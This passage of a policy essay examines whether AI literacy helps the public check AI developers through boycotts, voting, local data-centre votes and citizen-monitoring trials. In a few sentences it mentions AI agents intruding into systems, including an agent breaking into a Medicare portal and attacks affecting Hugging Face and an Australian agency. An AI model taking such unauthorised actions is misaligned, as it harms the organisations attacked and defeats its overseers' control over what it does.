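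*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that people typically used two or three AI chat services, which suggests that switching is easy. However, research from the University of Maryland's Smith School, using app-store data up to December 2025, found that major launches tended to expand the whole market for AI assistants, with little sign of rivals losing customers. These findings may be compatible, because someone who downloads a second free app can keep the first.

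With turnover this high, neither managers nor researchers can easily pick out the customers who left over safety. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records don't show why a customer chose a service. The rise in switching around new releases suggests that many people leave for a better model, which rewards developers for releasing models quickly.

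Most people who leave also end up with one of a few companies. Fideres, an economic consultancy, puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 85% of consumer use in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Someone who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and moved to Anthropic would soon have learned about Anthropic's own three intrusions, which is the situation Hirschman described.

An employee whose company has bought ChatGPT can't cancel the contract, and the company has to consider the cost of switching, which includes retraining staff and moving its data. But a bank that spends millions on AI can ask questions that no individual subscriber could and demand security guarantees before signing. Its purchasing staff may be a better audience for AI literacy teaching than the general public, at least for faults that threaten the bank itself.

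### When someone else bears the harm

The agent incidents harmed Hugging Face and an Australian government agency, but ChatGPT's subscribers got the same service as before, so they had no self-interested reason to leave. Public AI literacy can check developers through consumer choice only when careful users are among the people at risk.

A user who leaves on principle also faces the free-rider problem, because one person makes the sacrifice and everyone shares the benefit. People who reason this way will wait for others to act.

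Jill Klein, Craig Smith and Andrew John studied a boycott over factory closures in *Why We Boycott* (2004) and found that people were more likely to join if they thought it could make a difference or if joining made them feel better about themselves. They were less likely to join if they would miss the product. Lessons on civic AI literacy could strengthen the belief that a boycott can work, but lessons on using AI well might make the product harder to give up.

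### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then quickly restored GPT-4o after many users protested. According to Wu, the company later acknowledged that some users needed more time to adjust and preferred the older model's conversational style.

Almost every step in the market route was easy in this case. Users noticed the change as soon as they opened the app, and they knew who was responsible. They had strong personal reasons to object, which *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) divides into dependence on the model for work and emotional attachment to it. The same study found that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about fairness. OpenAI could also easily reverse the change, because it still had the old model.

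The victory lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with roughly two weeks' notice, despite continued protest on social media. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 challenges to AI systems and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They also found that it helped if people could attribute a tangible harm to someone and if the organisation had a workable alternative, and GPT-4o's users had both advantages.

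The protest changed a product feature, and it may have worked against safety. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Users could still reasonably object, since many simply wanted a tool that suited their work. Some also made demands about how the company makes decisions, asking for better notice and clearer rules about model changes.

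*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes how users in China responded when a provider removed an AI companion service. They combined boycotts and negative reviews with complaints to consumer-protection and telecommunications authorities. Hirschman thought this kind of mix of exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) was most effective, but the study does not establish whether it changed any decision.

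### The QuitGPT campaign

The best-documented attempt to punish a developer for its conduct is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026 and urges people to cancel ChatGPT. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused the department's terms, so people who objected had an obvious alternative.

App data show a sharp reaction. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on 28 February from the previous day. One-star reviews rose by 775% the same day, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) describes Claude's rise during the boycott. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than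 a year earlier, and 132% higher in April.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because they don't measure how many people left, and uninstalls would have risen somewhat over the year anyway if more people had the app. Someone can also delete an app and keep using the website. Tech Newsday reports that the web analytics company Similarweb thought factors other than the defence dispute may have contributed to Claude's growth.

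The campaign's own totals are also generous. Its count of more than 1.5 million participants included people who had only shared a message or registered on its website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives a later claim of 2.5 million signatures. OpenAI had 910 million weekly users across all its products in April, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (2026). Even if everyone who signed had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been about 0.3% of those users.

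OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced in early March that the company would add wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a change in conduct, not just in a product feature, so it is some evidence that users can influence a developer by leaving. But AI researchers and employees had also objected, and OpenAI did not withdraw from the deal. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June.

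Users could react to the deal because OpenAI had announced it. The campaign's supporters had no way of knowing that OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal that same June.

### From lost users to lost revenue

The share of its revenue that a developer loses in a boycott depends on how much of its income comes from consumers. If $c$ is that share and $s$ is the share of consumer spending that leaves, the loss is:

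$$L = c \times s$$

The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* gives real figures for $c$. OpenAI began 2026 with 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, and by August businesses brought in slightly more than half. The table uses 50% for August and assumes that business customers stay.

| Consumer spending that leaves | Revenue lost, start of 2026 | Revenue lost, August 2026 |
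|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 10% |

If 1% of users leave and they spend as much as the average user, OpenAI loses about 0.5% of its revenue. OpenAI has 910 million users, so 1% is 9.1 million people, nearly four times as many as signed up to QuitGPT. A boycott of the same size has less effect as businesses provide a larger share of OpenAI's revenue.

How much a developer loses depends as much on who leaves as on how many do. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI loses little when they leave. If all 2.5 million signatories had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or 1.5% of the $40 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by August. If only one in ten had been paying, the loss would have been $60 million.

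Fortune values the Pentagon contract at $200 million. If OpenAI received that in a single year, about 830,000 people, a third of the number QuitGPT claimed, would have to cancel $20 monthly subscriptions for a year to cost it the same amount. A boycott by paying customers could therefore plausibly outweigh one contract. It would be much less likely to outweigh the gain from releasing a leading model a few months early. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled in the year to August, and at that rate it would make up a $600 million loss in about 11 days.

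The calculation leaves out indirect effects. A boycott could deter recruits, investors or business customers, and OpenAI was more vulnerable than its growth suggests. In April it had reportedly missed its revenue targets, and its finance chief had warned that it might struggle to pay for future computing contracts without faster growth.

### When boycotts work

Boycotts succeed more often than this arithmetic suggests. In *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985), Monroe Friedman found that about a quarter of 90 boycotts achieved at least some of their aims. Brayden King studied later American boycotts in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) and found that companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. Both studies relied on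 boycotts that the press had covered, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

If King is right, the number of people who leave may matter less than how bad the company looks. That helps campaigners, who need a damaging story more than they need nine million people to leave. But they also depend on whoever uncovers it.

In 2011, Israeli consumers used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese after steep price rises. *Consumers' Activism* (2017), by Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel, estimates that demand would initially have been 30% higher without the boycott. The producers cut their prices at once and kept them low for years. The change in demand alone could not explain the size of the cuts, and the paper suggests that the companies also feared further publicity and regulation. Shoppers could check the producers' response by looking at the price on the shelf,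 whereas an AI developer that promises to test its agents more carefully can break that promise without its customers noticing.

Employees can see more than customers and are harder to replace. Pi and colleagues cite the protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project, far fewer than QuitGPT's 2.5 million, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

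## Voting and political pressure

Besides costing a developer money by leaving as customers, people can vote for candidates who would change the laws it has to obey. Voting also doesn't require anyone to give up a useful product. But voters have to know which candidate or measure would do what they want, and most have little reason to find out.

### Why few voters study AI policy

The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters can be rational to stay ignorant. Studying a policy takes hours, and it pays off only if it improves someone's vote and that vote then decides the election. Let $p$ be the chance that one vote is decisive, $q$ the chance that studying turns a worse vote into a better one, and $B$ the value of the better outcome. The expected benefit of studying is then:

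$$p \times q \times B$$

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If better AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, and studying the issue has a 10% chance of improving their vote, the expected benefit of studying is about a six-hundredth of a cent.

The expected benefit is much larger for voters who care about other people. If the better policy is worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, the same calculation gives an expected benefit of $55, which might justify an evening's reading. But voters could also spend that evening reading about any other issue in the election. In 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing.

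AI literacy teaching makes it easier to learn about AI policy, but it doesn't make any one vote more likely to matter, so voters may still have little reason to learn. Compulsory lessons avoid this problem because pupils have to attend. Citizens' assemblies avoid it by giving a few randomly chosen people time and a reason to study.

### Voting by cue

Voters may not need to know much about a policy if they know who supports it. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures on insurance reform, and insurers spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters. Those who knew neither the contents nor the industry's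 position voted differently.

This comparison was between people who already differed, so learning the industry's position may not have changed their votes, though it is a plausible explanation. The only measure that passed was Proposition 103, which ordered cuts in insurance rates. Insurers opposed it, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader supported it.

Voters have a harder time using funding as a cue on AI, because AI companies and their investors fund both sides. In the November 2026 midterm elections for Congress, two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates) campaigned on AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while the other, Public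 First, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

Voters who know only that "AI money" supports a candidate cannot tell which policy the candidate favours. They also need to know which network is paying and what it wants. Any course in civic AI literacy could sensibly teach this in a few minutes, but the lesson helps only if voters can see who paid for an advertisement and why. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that provided the model for these networks, ran many advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency.

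### What a majority can know

There is also a mathematical reason to hope that poorly informed voters can choose well. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a vote between two options, one of which is right. If each of 1,001 voters is right with probability $p$, and they decide independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

$$P = \sum_{k=501}^{1001} \binom{1001}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{1001-k}$$

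The formula adds up the chances of every result in which at least 501 voters are right. If $p$ is 51%, about 511 voters will be right on average, give or take 16. That is only about ten more than the 501 needed, but it is enough to make the majority right about 74% of the time. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time.

This may be the best theoretical argument for mass AI literacy, because tiny improvements in voters' accuracy could have large effects. Moving every voter from being right 49% of the time to 51% would take an effect of only 0.05 SD, which is half the upper end of the plausible range for financial education's effect on behaviour. The gain is greater in larger electorates. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time.

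The argument depends heavily on voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose that 101 of the 1,001 voters copy the same commentator and the other 900 decide for themselves:

| Voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 51% of the time | 74% |
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 49% of the time | 26% |
| 900 independent voters at 51%, and 101 who copy a commentator who is right 51% of the time | 51% |
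| 900 independent voters at 51%, and 101 who copy a commentator who is right 80% of the time | 80% |

About 459 of the 900 independent voters vote correctly. If the commentator is right, the 100 voters who copy the commentator raise the total to about 560, a comfortable majority. If the commentator is wrong, the total stays at about 459 and the majority is almost certainly wrong. When a tenth of the voters copy one person, they remove nearly all the benefit of having a crowd.

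Lupia's cues are shared sources of this kind. They help when the source is reliable, as the last row shows, but the electorate then judges only about as well as the people it follows. A course that every pupil takes is also a shared source, so a mistake in it would reach all of them. Condorcet's result also assumes that one option is right, but disagreements about AI policy are often about values, such as how much innovation to give up for safety.

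### Majorities already want regulation

Surveys consistently find that most people want AI regulation, though few of them have taken a course on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one of the more detailed surveys, of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

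Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They preferred governments to firms, and international to national rules, by only about 3 points each.

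The preference for safety was 22 points in the UK, 21 in Germany and 17 in the US. It was only 3 points in India and 1 in China, and neither figure was quite statistically significant. The case that a majority already favours safety is therefore much weaker in those two countries.

Other surveys point the same way:

- In seven EU countries that YouGov surveyed in 2025, between 55% and 73% of people thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI's development. Only 11% to 20% thought it more important for technology to develop freely, as Euronews (2025) reported.
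- IE University's *European Tech Insights* surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries in October 2025. Asked for Europe's top technological goal, 42% chose safety and resilience, 36% inclusion and 22% competitiveness.
- A Dutch research programme surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US in April 2025. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people generally opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted governments to decide when it is safe. They also wanted a right to complain, but thought that only high-risk systems should be regulated, and many were ambivalent about the details.

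People can tell a pollster that they want regulation without giving anything up. None of these surveys shows how many would change their vote over it, or accept a worse or more expensive product to get it.

### The weak link between knowledge and support

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI supported regulating it more strongly. The difference was 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.16 standard deviations, after adjusting for age, education, income and several attitudes. Support was 0.63 points higher among people who thought AI was a risk than among those who thought it was an opportunity, and 0.66 points higher among highly educated people than among the least educated.

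This link doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them want more regulation, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Careless answers could also create part of the link, because a person who clicks without reading will tend to fail the knowledge test and give a middling answer about regulation. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this part of their analysis as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

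The knowledge test was also very thin. It had three multiple-choice questions, and people counted as knowledgeable only if they got all of them right:

- Which of these is an AI application? (Face recognition for unlocking a phone. The wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener.)
- Which of these companies is known for developing AI? (Anthropic. The wrong answers included the shipping company Maersk.)
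- Which of these is a feared consequence of AI? (Convincing fake videos. The wrong answers included a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles.)

Only about 23% of people got all three questions right. Even a perfect score is only weak evidence that someone can judge an AI system, and it is no evidence that they know who approves the system's release or how to challenge that decision. The knowledgeable group preferred safety to innovation by about the same margin as everyone else. But its preference for government rules over rules made by firms was stronger, which is more relevant to checking developers.

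A German study adds evidence that people can want regulation without knowing much about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, but only about 23% had heard of the EU's planned rules.

Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which answers predicted support for legal requirements. People's views on whether the EU's rules were too strict accounted for 32.9% of the variation, the party they intended to vote for 13.4%, and recent media coverage they had seen 12.3%. How well informed they felt accounted for 0.5% and education for 0.3%. These figures don't establish causes, and people who feel informed may not be. Support was also so widespread that there was little variation to explain. Even among people who thought the EU's rules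 were too strict, 73% wanted legal requirements of some kind.

Majorities in most of the countries surveyed already want regulation, so a lack of public support does not seem to be preventing stricter rules there. A campaign that only persuaded more people to want regulation would add to those majorities. Education might also make people care more about the issue when they vote, or help them tell a strong law from a weak one.

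### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

If public opinion controlled AI policy, governments in Europe and the US would have been tightening it. Their actual record is mixed:

| Measure | What happened | Did it match majority opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year ban on state AI rules in the US | The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on large developers | Governors signed both in 2025 | Yes |
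| The EU's AI liability directive, meant to help people harmed by AI claim compensation | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 | No |
| A US executive order against state AI laws | President Trump signed it in December 2025 | No |
| The EU's AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act | The EU relaxed some duties in 2026 but banned some harmful uses | Partly |

The Omnibus shows that a government can respond to public concern and still loosen its rules. In The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU was listening to citizens and described the package as "simpler, innovation-friendly rules for AI". From December 2026, the package also bans AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, a measure campaigners welcomed.

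Almost anyone can understand why such tools are harmful. Companies will notice a change to the documents a developer must file, but few other people will. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on issues most voters ignore, because politicians then rely on its expertise and lobbyists. Its advantage shrinks when an issue becomes prominent. This could explain why the proposed ban on state rules, which was easy to describe and attack, failed so badly. It also suggests a more specific use for civic AI literacy, helping people keep paying attention after a law passes, when officials and companies settle the details.

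Popular laws can still be weak. Most voters who supported the new state laws could not have foreseen that the laws might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

### Whose preferences policy follows

The best-known evidence that ordinary voters lack influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared what Americans wanted with what the federal government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. When they took account of the views of rich Americans and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect. If one in five rich people supported a change, it had an 18% chance of happening, compared with 45% if four in five did.

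Critics argue that the data can't support such a strong conclusion. Middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the two groups' majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those, and middle-income Americans on 47%. Omar Bashir questioned in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) whether the original statistical method could reliably detect the average citizen's influence.

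The two results are partly compatible. Average citizens may often get what they want because richer people want it too, as Gilens and Page acknowledged. Sharing the preferences of the rich gives citizens no way to win when the rich disagree with them. But if the middle class wins 47% of those disputes, it is hard to call it powerless.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation in AI was 8.5 points weaker, but its preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Wealthy and educated people might therefore support public oversight of AI developers but want it to be less cautious than other people do.

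If Gilens and Page are right, raising the average voter's AI literacy would do little to change national policy, and campaigners should concentrate on organisations that can compete with business lobbies. Mass education has more promise if their critics are right. Either way, most proposals for change fail, even popular ones, because small groups have many chances to block them in the American system. This favours developers whenever existing law leaves them free to act.

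### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors tried to influence national policy directly in the November 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. This figure covers both super PAC networks, so it includes money spent in favour of stronger safeguards.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, a network that wanted light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated a prominent opponent but did not get a supporter of its own policy nominated.

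Both networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the general election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. The largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

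The AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined election results look just as bad. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election, and the industries had backed the losing side in nine. But cryptocurrency groups spent most of the two industries' money, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. Republicans also did badly across the country, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of what voters thought about AI.

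Claims of success need the same caution, because a donor can achieve almost any success rate by giving small sums to people who are going to win anyway. A spokesman for Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

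Such donations may still buy influence, since they reward politicians who are friendly to the industry. White argues that much of the super PACs' power comes from politicians' fear of them, which a visible defeat reduces. Lobbying doesn't depend on election results in the same way. Meta, for example, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying across all issues in 2024. The midterms are evidence that money struggles to win elections for an unpopular industry, but they are weaker evidence that the public now controls AI policy.

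### Local votes on data centres

Residents have much more direct power over data centres, because an AI developer or its suppliers usually need planning approval and a power connection before they can build one. Councils can refuse approval, and in some places voters can decide directly.

Voters rejected data centres in most of the local ballot measures held alongside the November 2026 midterms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, found that voters across ten states supported restrictions on data centres. These votes aren't a random sample of American opinion, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

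Opposition to data centres also helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes voters choosing candidates who promised to block data centres. Texas elected a senator, James Talarico, who wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them. Its next governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a temporary halt to building them. These are promises so far, and a US senator can't repeal a state tax exemption.

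Familiar local concerns seem to have driven most of this opposition. Betz names electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. In Texas, one estimate puts the cost of the tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion. According to a local organiser interviewed in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), rural voters there connected the exemption with school closures.

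People don't need to understand AI to hold any of these views. They would have similar reasons to oppose a large factory that used as much power and paid as little tax. They did need to know procedures, such as how to put a measure on the ballot or when the council would vote, and that knowledge is part of civic AI literacy. Some voters were probably also expressing a wider dislike of AI. One campaigner told Sledge that companies had underestimated fears about jobs and resentment of AI systems "that no one asked for". The election results alone don't distinguish between these motives.

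Local opposition had already stopped or delayed many data center projects before the midterms. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted $64 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents blocked $18 billion of this and delayed the rest, though other problems may have contributed to some of the delays.

Local opposition to a data centre often moves or changes the project instead of ending it. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large development called Project Blue, partly because of the water it would use. The developer pursued the project outside the city's control, with a new cooling system that would need much less water. Residents had influenced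 the design of the building but had no say over any AI training done there.

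## Trials of citizen monitoring and professional audit

The data centre votes show that residents can stop a company from building, but not whether informing people made them more likely to do so. Randomised trials could test that directly. None seem to have involved AI developers, but researchers have run them with village officials, health workers and politicians, mostly in poorer countries. One team has also run a related experiment on professional auditors.

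### Indonesian village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested citizen monitoring and professional audits in the same experiment. In 2003, 608 villages on Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. In each village, a team bought the materials and hired the workers, so it had many chances to steal.

In some villages, chosen by lottery, officials learned before construction that government auditors would definitely inspect the project and read out their findings at a public meeting. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

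Olken used a separate lottery to choose which villages would get more public participation. In those villages, his staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, which the staff summarised at the meetings.

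To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated how much material each road contained, and checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village reported spending. The project also built four short roads without theft, to measure how much sand and gravel is lost in normal construction.

| What changed | Spending measured | Missing without the change | Missing with it |
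|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | Whole road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | Whole road | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations | Wages only | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations | Materials only | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Invitations and comment forms sent through schools | Whole road | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Invitations and comment forms sent through neighbourhood heads | Whole road | 25.2% | 27.8% |

The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Most of them took place after the engineers took their measurements, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses. An audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

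The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, but missing spending fell by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Villagers took serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier, at only 3% of meetings.

Participation worked better on wages because individual workers had money at stake. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work for free and then billing the project for their wages. A worker who discovered this could demand the money. Missing gravel makes the road worse for everyone, so confronting officials about it has the same free-rider problem as a boycott.

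Lack of information doesn't seem to explain the difference. Olken's household survey suggests that villagers knew, if anything, slightly more about theft of materials than of wages, though they were poor at detecting either. This weakens the claim that literacy leads to accountability, because people acted where they had a personal reason to, not where they knew most.

The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, seem to have given the forms to its supporters. In villages where the heads distributed the forms, the comments were more positive even though more money was missing.

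The difference between the effects of audits and citizen monitoring is less certain than summaries of the experiment suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the invitations, calculated from Olken's figures, runs from a fall of nine points to a rise of five, so the invitations could have been as effective as the audits. Estimates of the audits' effect also range from five to nine points, depending on the statistical method.

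Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages where an audit was not certain, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect a credible auditor to do it. If so, Olken's average effect understates what citizens can do on their own.

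But citizens may also make audits more effective. The audits reduced theft most where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages. These findings are compatible because citizens who leave inspection to an auditor can still vote on the results.

The audits had limits too. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and seldom proved theft. Officials also seem to have adapted by giving project jobs to relatives, since the auditors did not check who was hired. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get a job on the project in audited villages.

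### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reported a much more impressive result for citizen monitoring. In 25 rural communities in Uganda, local organisations held meetings and presented a report card on the nearest public clinic. The card covered topics including drug supply and how staff dealt with patients, and compared the clinic with others and with national standards. Villagers and staff then agreed on an improvement plan, and the organisers returned six months later to check progress. Another 25 communities had no meetings and served as the comparison group.

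A year later, staff in the first group were absent less often and patients waited less. Björkman and Svensson also reported that deaths among children under five had fallen by 33%, which would rival some of the best medical programmes. In a follow-up paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (2017), Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson reported a one-year fall of 26%. They found that child mortality was still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began, with very little further contact.

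The follow-up also tested a cheaper version of the meetings, without report cards, in a separate set of 25 communities. These meetings had little effect on care or health. People without the cards mostly drew up plans that depended on more support from the government or charities, while those who had them concentrated on absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which the clinic could fix itself.

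This is probably the best evidence in these trials that information helps citizens hold an organisation to account. But the useful information was specific to each clinic, and researchers had to collect it through expensive surveys. Citizens would not have learned from a general course on how clinics work that their own nurses were absent more often than those in the next district.

The health gains may be smaller than first reported. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed that staff behaviour had improved. However, vaccination rates had been higher in the first group before the programme began. The effects on child deaths and weight became smaller and less certain once they accounted for where the local organisations had already been working. Fifty communities is a small sample for measuring child deaths, and small trials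 that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

### The larger Ugandan trial

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, report a trial that copied the 2009 programme as closely as possible in a much larger sample of 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Starting in 2014, organisers used report cards, held separate meetings for villagers and staff and a joint meeting to agree on a plan, and returned every six months.

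After 20 months, citizens were not monitoring their health centres more or putting more pressure on staff. They did not use the centres more, and child mortality had not fallen. The estimates rule out an increase in monitoring of more than about 0.06 standard deviations.

Care improved slightly, by 0.07 SD, and patients' satisfaction rose by 0.08 SD. Key drugs also ran out less often. Since citizens had not increased their pressure, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced staff directly. The effect on care was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. Unlike the villagers, these officials could discipline staff. But they were not assigned to meetings at random, so the health centres where they attended may have differed in other ways.

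Raffler and colleagues think the two trials had different results mainly because Uganda had changed. About 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2004, compared with 59 in 2014, so there were fewer deaths that better basic care could prevent. In the part of their sample where child mortality was still high, the programme did reduce it. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the rate was 145, also reduced child deaths, apparently because more people went to the clinics. Citizen pressure did not increase there.

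This explanation is plausible for the health gains, but it doesn't explain why only the earlier programme led citizens to put more pressure on staff. Chance may have exaggerated the 2009 results. Of the health trials that Raffler and colleagues compare, including others in Indonesia, Tanzania and India, only the 2009 trial reported an increase in citizen pressure, the step on which the AI claim depends.

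Citizens in the later trial had several reasons not to act. Fewer than one in five households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Those who saw a bad report card couldn't easily tell whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies, and staff could always blame the government. Villagers also had no obvious way to punish a bad health worker. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues describe a programme in Kenya that gave parents such power over teachers. It trained parents to assess teachers on temporary contracts and gave them a say in whether to renew those contracts, and pupils learned significantly more.

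### Telling voters how politicians perform

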